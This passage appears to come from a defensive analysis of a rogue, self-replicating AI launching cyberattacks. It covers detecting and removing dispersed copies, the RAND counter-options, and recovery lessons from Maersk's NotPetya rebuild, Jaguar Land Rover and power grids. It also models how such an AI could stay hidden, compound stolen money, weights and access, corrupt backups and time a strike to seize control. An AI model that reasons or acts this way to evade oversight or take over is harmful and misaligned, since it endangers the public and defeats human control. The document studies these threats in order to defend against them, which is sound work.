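A complete clean-up in one attempt is much less likely to succeed. Suppose defenders find 500 copies and each has a 1 per cent chance of escaping removal, independently of the others. The chance that they remove all 500 is

0.99^500 ≈ 0.0066

or less than 1 per cent, and there may be copies they never found.

How easily a copy can be detected depends on where its model runs. Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 experts, consider traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models the most reliable sign currently available. A copy that runs entirely on its own machine doesn't create that traffic. They rate the chances of detecting an AI's spread across infrastructure as low for outsiders, but high for regulators if they could see the providers' private records. Nobody has confirmed a case of the kind they describe, so their methods have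 not faced a real test.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines what the United States could do quickly and alone against an AI whose copies had already spread around the world. One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics with electromagnetic pulses. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with strong pulses would take 50 to 100 explosions. A windowless metal building would weaken the pulse tenfold, so data centres might survive an attack that destroyed the power grid that people rely on. Other nuclear states could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

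A second option is to shut down the internet. Twelve organisations, nine of them based in the United States, run the 13 root servers at the top of the system that turns web names into numerical addresses. If these servers went down, most lookups would probably fail after a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Withdrawing the routes of the largest networks would do more, although many of those networks belong to foreign companies. More than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables are too many to disconnect entirely, but Vermeer thinks disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchange points and certain groups of cables would disrupt most traffic.

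Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. Copies with their own chips and power would keep running, and people would have to find them without coordinating online.

Vermeer's last option is to release other software against the AI. "Digital vermin" would spread to the AI's computers and use up their capacity, while a "hunter/killer" AI would find and remove the hostile copies. The compute majority could help, because the hunter could use whole data centres while its opponent had to take whatever machines it could find. But limits that kept the hunter under human control might also make it too weak to win. Vermeer considers such software more promising than the other options, although it is still highly speculative.

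He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable and that prevention and advance planning matter most. This is a strong warning about the case he chose, an AI that is already widely dispersed, threatens humanity and can survive without people to maintain its machines. He deliberately leaves out more local measures, such as cutting the power to data centres or isolating parts of a network. These would be the obvious response to an AI whose chips were in a few large buildings. Dubber and Lazar concede that an AI that dispersed to avoid these measures would run more slowly.

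### Permanent loss and permanent advantage

A permanent loss is something defenders never get back, such as a life or the secrecy of a fingerprint. A permanent strategic advantage is a position from which, whatever the defenders do, the attacker can keep gaining on them or stop them from resisting. The personnel-records theft was a permanent loss for the United States, but it didn't give China control of the American government. Similarly, defenders may never find one surviving copy of an AI on a forgotten server, but that copy may never do anything important.

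A gain becomes an advantage only if it helps the attacker grow faster than the defenders. Suppose an attacker has 1 unit of computing power, the defenders have 99, and the attacker uses its gains to increase its computing power by 10 per cent a month. If the defenders' total stays the same, the attacker catches up after about 48 months. If their total grows by 5 per cent a month, catching up takes about 99 months. If they also remove a tenth of the attacker's computing power at the end of each month, the attacker's total shrinks.

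Money can compound in this way because it buys computing power. Air and colleagues put the price of renting two H100 chips at $5 to $8 an hour. At that price, the whole Bybit haul would pay for between 43,000 and 68,000 H100s for a year, a large addition to the 160,000 in the story. The 28 per cent that investigators lost track of would pay for 12,000 to 19,000. But a cloud company would probably ask who wanted that many chips, and it could switch them off if it learned that the customer was a hostile AI.

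Hidden access can also grow, when a supplier's network leads into those of its customers. Weights become more valuable with every chip the attacker captures. Copies that are already running can find more machines, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that they would also improve through selection, since copies that were better at hiding or earning money would outcompete the rest. Selection requires copies to differ and to pass on their differences, which exact copies of the same weights don't do unless they rewrite their instructions or retrain themselves. If they did, defenders who removed only the easily detected copies would help select for ones that hide better.

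Broken machinery and deaths don't compound, although destroying data centres would reduce the defenders' 99 units. Such damage also reveals that an attack is under way, as an open threat does. Spending stolen money leaves a trail, and spreading to new machines produces large file transfers and unusual chip use. In *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional variation on the AI 2027 scenario, repeated crises caused by self-replicating AIs push rival powers to cooperate. An attacker would have to consider that governments might react this way, though fiction is not evidence that they would.

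Copied information, stolen model weights and hidden access expose the attacker least and are among the gains most likely to help it later. A patient AI could collect all of them through ordinary espionage, without a strike. It would have reason to reveal itself by striking only if a strike could gain something that espionage could not, such as control of enough chips to change the balance of computing power, and if it could then stop the owners from switching those chips off.

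## Recovery and rebuilding as an alternative to stopping the first strike

Gartzke argues that the damage from most cyberattacks is temporary. If he is right, a first strike is worth less the faster defenders can restore services. Defenders could lose the opening hours and still defeat the strike by rebuilding quickly, and an AI that expected this might decide not to attack.

### What a slow recovery costs

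Earthquake engineers measure damage by the area between normal service and actual service over time, and the same measure works for a cyberattack. Let Q(t) be the share of its normal service that an organisation provides t days after the attack. The loss is

Loss = ∫ [1 − Q(t)] dt

in days of normal service. Suppose a strike leaves the hospital group treating 20 per cent of its usual patients for 10 days, after which it returns steadily to normal over another 20. It loses

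0.8 × 10 + ½ × 0.8 × 20 = 16 days

of normal service. Suppose too that such an attack has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, and that the group can afford one improvement:

| Improvement | Chance the attack succeeds | Days lost if it does | Expected days lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 16 | 8 |
| Better prevention | 40% | 16 | 6.4 |
| Paper procedures that keep half the service running | 50% | 10 | 5 |
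| Restoration twice as fast | 50% | 8 | 4 |

Halving the recovery time helps as much as halving the chance of a successful attack. To help more than faster recovery in this case, prevention would have to bring that chance below 25 per cent, which is difficult when the attacker has a zero-day and can choose when to strike. A good backup is useful whichever flaw the attacker used, even one nobody had thought of.

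However, the measure counts all lost days equally. Closing an intensive care unit for one day loses as much service as running it at 90 per cent of capacity for ten days, but would probably kill more people. The measure also leaves out any data the attacker copied.

### How Maersk rebuilt its network

On 27 June 2017, the NotPetya malware entered the network of Maersk, a Danish company that ships about one in five of the world's containers. It arrived through an update to accounting software that firms use to do business in Ukraine.

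Recovery begins with stopping the damage. Adam Banks, a former Maersk technology executive, ordered the whole network shut down, which took six to eight hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk’s Former CISO* (2025). But Computer Weekly quotes him as saying that the worm infected 55,000 users' machines and 7,000 servers within seven minutes, and then "basically ran out of things to infect". In the timing test's terms, G was seven minutes and R alone was at least six hours. Eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked.

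Next, defenders need a copy of their systems that they trust to be clean. Microsoft broke the worm's encryption, but staff would have had to unlock every machine separately. Banks thinks he saved 8 to 10 days by rebuilding them all from a clean copy instead of waiting for antivirus companies to produce a fix.

The rebuilt machines then needed a record of who was allowed to use them, which Maersk kept in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. *Detecting and Mitigating AD Compromises*, a government security guide, explains that whoever controls the directory can reach every system it manages, so defenders who restore files before securing the directory may give the intruder access to those files again.

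Maersk had about 150 directory servers, which copied one another, and NotPetya wiped all of them except one that a power cut had taken offline. Banks and Andy Powell, who later ran Maersk's security, both place the surviving server in Lagos, Nigeria, though it is often said to have been in Ghana, as in teaching slides from Temple University (2021). The company sent its jet to collect the hard drive, which Banks thinks saved up to four weeks. Restoring the directory still took nine days, Powell told a conference, according to The Daily Swig's *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*. He thought the target should be 24 hours.

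Restoring the data was easier because the worm had not infected the main storage systems, but the index that showed what was in each backup was on an infected server.

Before reconnecting anything, defenders have to make sure the attack won't start again. The consulting firm Deloitte analyzed the worm to learn how to stop it from reinfecting the new machines. Deloitte's *UK Impact Report* says the firm's staff also checked the security of more than 1,200 new servers in ten days.

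The last task is to look for hidden ways the attacker could get back in. This would matter more after an attack by an AI that had spent weeks in the network, and might have left several, than after a worm like NotPetya, which mainly spread and destroyed data.

Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said the company reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. He would normally have expected this to take at least six months, according to CIO Dive. Banks says the business took three months to get fully back online, so the ten days cover only the main reinstallation.

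Meanwhile, staff worked by hand. They organised themselves over WhatsApp, used Post-it notes and opened containers to find out what was inside, worrying especially about medicines that might spoil. Snabe said that volume fell by only 20 per cent while Maersk had almost no working computers. Over ten days, that would be a loss of

0.2 × 10 = 2 days

of normal volume. The true loss was probably greater, since the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017) describes two weeks of disruption. Even so, a company that had lost nearly all its office computers kept most of its cargo moving.

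The cost is less certain than the dates. Maersk's *2017 Annual Report* says the attack reduced profits by $250 million to $300 million. Banks now puts the cost of the attack and recovery at $700 million, excluding lost revenue. Some of that money may have bought equipment whose cost Maersk spread over later years, but this is a guess.

### Jaguar Land Rover

The British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) recovered more slowly. After an attack at the end of August 2025 it shut down its computer systems, and its factories stopped for five weeks from 1 September. By 25 September, while its factories were still stopped, JLR had restored enough capacity to process invoices and start clearing its overdue payments to suppliers, and its spare-parts centre was returning to full operation, according to its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025). Four days later, JLR announced that some manufacturing would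 resume within days.

Paying suppliers early was sensible, because a factory can't reopen if the companies that make its parts have gone bankrupt. The British government also agreed to guarantee most of a £1.5 billion loan to JLR. A recovery plan therefore has to cover money as well as machines. If a strike hit hundreds of companies, governments could face many requests for similar help in the same week.

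In October 2025, the Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent non-profit that estimates the cost of major cyber incidents, estimated that the Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) hack cost the British economy £1.9 billion. *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025) reports that the Centre counted about 5,000 affected businesses and did not expect a full recovery until January 2026. According to BusinessCloud, the Centre's estimate ranged from £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, depending on how quickly JLR restored operations, and most of the loss was lost production. Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* reports the Centre's warning that the figure could rise if the attack had significantly affected factory equipment.

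By the area measure, JLR lost at least 35 days of production, while Maersk lost perhaps two days of volume. Part of the difference is probably due to the kind of work each company does. A ship can keep sailing while staff write container numbers on paper, but a car factory has to bring thousands of parts together at the right moment, which is hard to do without computers. An attacker planning a first strike would prefer to target organisations with no manual fallback.

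### Restarting a power grid

A power grid is harder to restart than a company because most power stations need electricity to start. After a total blackout, engineers perform a *black start*. They start a small generator that needs no outside power, use it to power a nearby line and start a larger station, and gradually join up the separate parts of the grid. If they connect too many customers too soon, the grid can collapse again.

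DARPA's RADICS programme, which began in the mid-2010s, aimed to restore power within seven days of a cyberattack too severe for power companies to recover from by themselves. In November 2018 it held an exercise on Plum Island, off Long Island, where engineers and security specialists tried to restart a small grid of real equipment without outside power while another team kept attacking it. The programme developed sensors that could show the grid's true state when control-room screens might be displaying false data, and emergency networks that let power companies communicate without their usual systems.

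The exercises tested recovery under attack, which few plans do. But they took place on an island with a few substations, so they can't show how long a national grid would take to recover, and the participants knew an attack was coming.

The Ukrainian blackouts ended within hours because staff could operate switches by hand and the main equipment still worked. If an attack destroyed large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity on the grid, recovery could take years. These transformers can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers usually build each one to order. In 2024 the US National Infrastructure Advisory Council reported delivery times of 80 to 210 weeks.

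Spares can shorten the wait. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security and its partners moved three prototype emergency transformers by road from St Louis to Houston and had them working within a week. A region with five spare transformers might recover in weeks from an attack that destroyed five, but if the attack destroyed twenty, fifteen sites would have to wait for replacements to be manufactured or manage with less power. But sabotaging twenty transformers through software would be much harder than wiping twenty servers, and neither of the attacks in Ukraine caused this kind of damage.

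### Backups that an attacker can't reach

Suppose the hospital group keeps three backups, each with a 90 per cent chance of surviving an attack. If the chances are independent, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that at least one survives. If an attacker can delete all three with one stolen administrator password, that chance may be no better than 90 per cent. Maersk's 150 directory servers protected it against a fire in any one office but not against a worm that could reach them all. It should already have kept an offline copy, but it had one only because of the power cut.

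Copies of data kept abroad protect against physical attacks. About a week before Russia's invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's parliament changed the law to let the government move its data to cloud companies, including their data centres in other countries. Russia targeted a government data centre in one of its early missile attacks, but by then Ukraine had begun spreading its systems across Europe. A hacker with the right password could still reach an overseas copy, so it also needs separate accounts, and preferably a period during which nobody can delete it.

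An attacker that waits before striking can spoil backups in the meantime. If the hostile AI enters the hospital group's network on 1 June and attacks on 1 July, every backup made in between may contain its hidden programs. Going back to the copy from 31 May would lose a month of patient records. The group could instead reinstall its programs from clean originals and take only the records from the later backups, since a list of blood tests can't run code by itself. That works unless the AI has also altered the records. If it deleted allergies from some patients' records, every later copy would have the same gap, and staff might need paper records or another hospital's files to find it.

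Dubber and Lazar recommend keeping paper copies of essential records, manual controls for water and power systems, and recovery plans that don't rely on the network. They note that much of this advice is old, and that many organisations have ignored it because of the cost or because they trusted their outer defences.

### When everyone has to rebuild at once

Deloitte and IBM supplied 10,000 people to support Maersk's own staff, and companies that had escaped the attack lent it cloud engineers. Maersk still ran short of USB sticks, because no shop had enough for its plan to send clean software to every office. According to Banks, NotPetya had hit about 7,000 companies, and when he phoned Microsoft's chief executive, he learned that others had already called that day.

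A first strike could make such shortages much worse. Suppose each of the 400 victims in the story needs 50 outside specialists for 10 days, and only 2,000 specialists are available. They can help 40 victims at a time, so the first group recovers after 10 days and the last after 100. If the victims' services stay down until the specialists finish, the average outage lasts 55 days, compared with 10 if every recovery could start at once. Somebody would also have to decide whether the water company or the hospital gets help first, and it would be better to agree on that beforehand.

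AI working for the defenders could relieve the shortage of experts. Copies of a trusted model could configure and check thousands of machines at the same time, which might cut this part of Maersk's ten-day recovery to one day. AI would help less with work that needs people and parts, such as replacing a transformer.

The AI would also need working data centres. If the strike cut off nine-tenths of the coalition's computing power, the owners of the rest would have to devote about a tenth of it to recovery to match an attacker with 1 per cent of the world's chips. There may also be circular dependencies. A power company might need a cloud service to restart the grid, while the cloud service needs the grid for electricity. To avoid this, the power company could keep a smaller model and its recovery instructions on its own machines, with a generator to run them.

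The attacker may also return while defenders are rebuilding. Suppose the hospital group needs ten days in a row without a break-in, and each day there is a 20 per cent chance that the AI breaks in and forces it to start again. Rebuilding would take about 42 days on average. If the group could instead divide the work into five two-day parts and isolate each part once it was finished, a new attack would ruin only the part in progress, and the average would fall to about 14 days. Dividing a network into separate sections, which Dubber and Lazar recommend for containing an intruder, therefore also speeds up recovery.

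Dubber and Lazar warn that completely removing an AI that repairs itself across many machines could require rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications. Defenders would have to restore hospitals and other services before they had completely removed the AI, and be ready to do so more than once. Sulmeyer told ChinaTalk that society will have to become resilient faster because AI will speed up attacks.

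### Would fast recovery deter a hostile AI?

Lohn notes that, in theory, a technology that helps defence more than offence gives each side less reason to attack. Faster recovery could have this effect even if it stopped no intrusions. Suppose an AI values lasting control at 100, staying hidden at 20 and being caught at 0. If services would be down for two months, it thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of turning the chaos into lasting control. Striking is then worth 30, so it strikes. If services would return within five days, it puts the chance at 5 per cent. Striking is then worth 5, so it stays hidden.

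Like the defences Buterin proposes, fast recovery would do little to deter an AI that expected to be deleted anyway. It would also fail to deter an AI that underestimated how quickly people could recover. Even Maersk's chairman thought the work the company did in ten days would normally take six months, so an outsider could easily make that mistake. Defenders could publish the results of recovery exercises to correct the mistake, while keeping secret where the backups are and which systems they would restore first.

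A deterred AI might turn to espionage instead, because fast recovery doesn't undo theft. According to teiss, hackers allegedly took and leaked up to 350 gigabytes of JLR's data, including source code and employee information. Reopening the factories could not make that data secret again. Restoring a hospital's computers likewise cannot undo patient deaths.

Recovery is therefore a good substitute for some prevention, but not all of it. The hospital group could reasonably accept a slightly higher risk to its appointment system if it can rebuild that system in a day. It should spend its prevention budget first on the machines that keep patients alive and on the records that can never be made private again once exposed. It can protect some of those records by deleting them when it no longer needs them.
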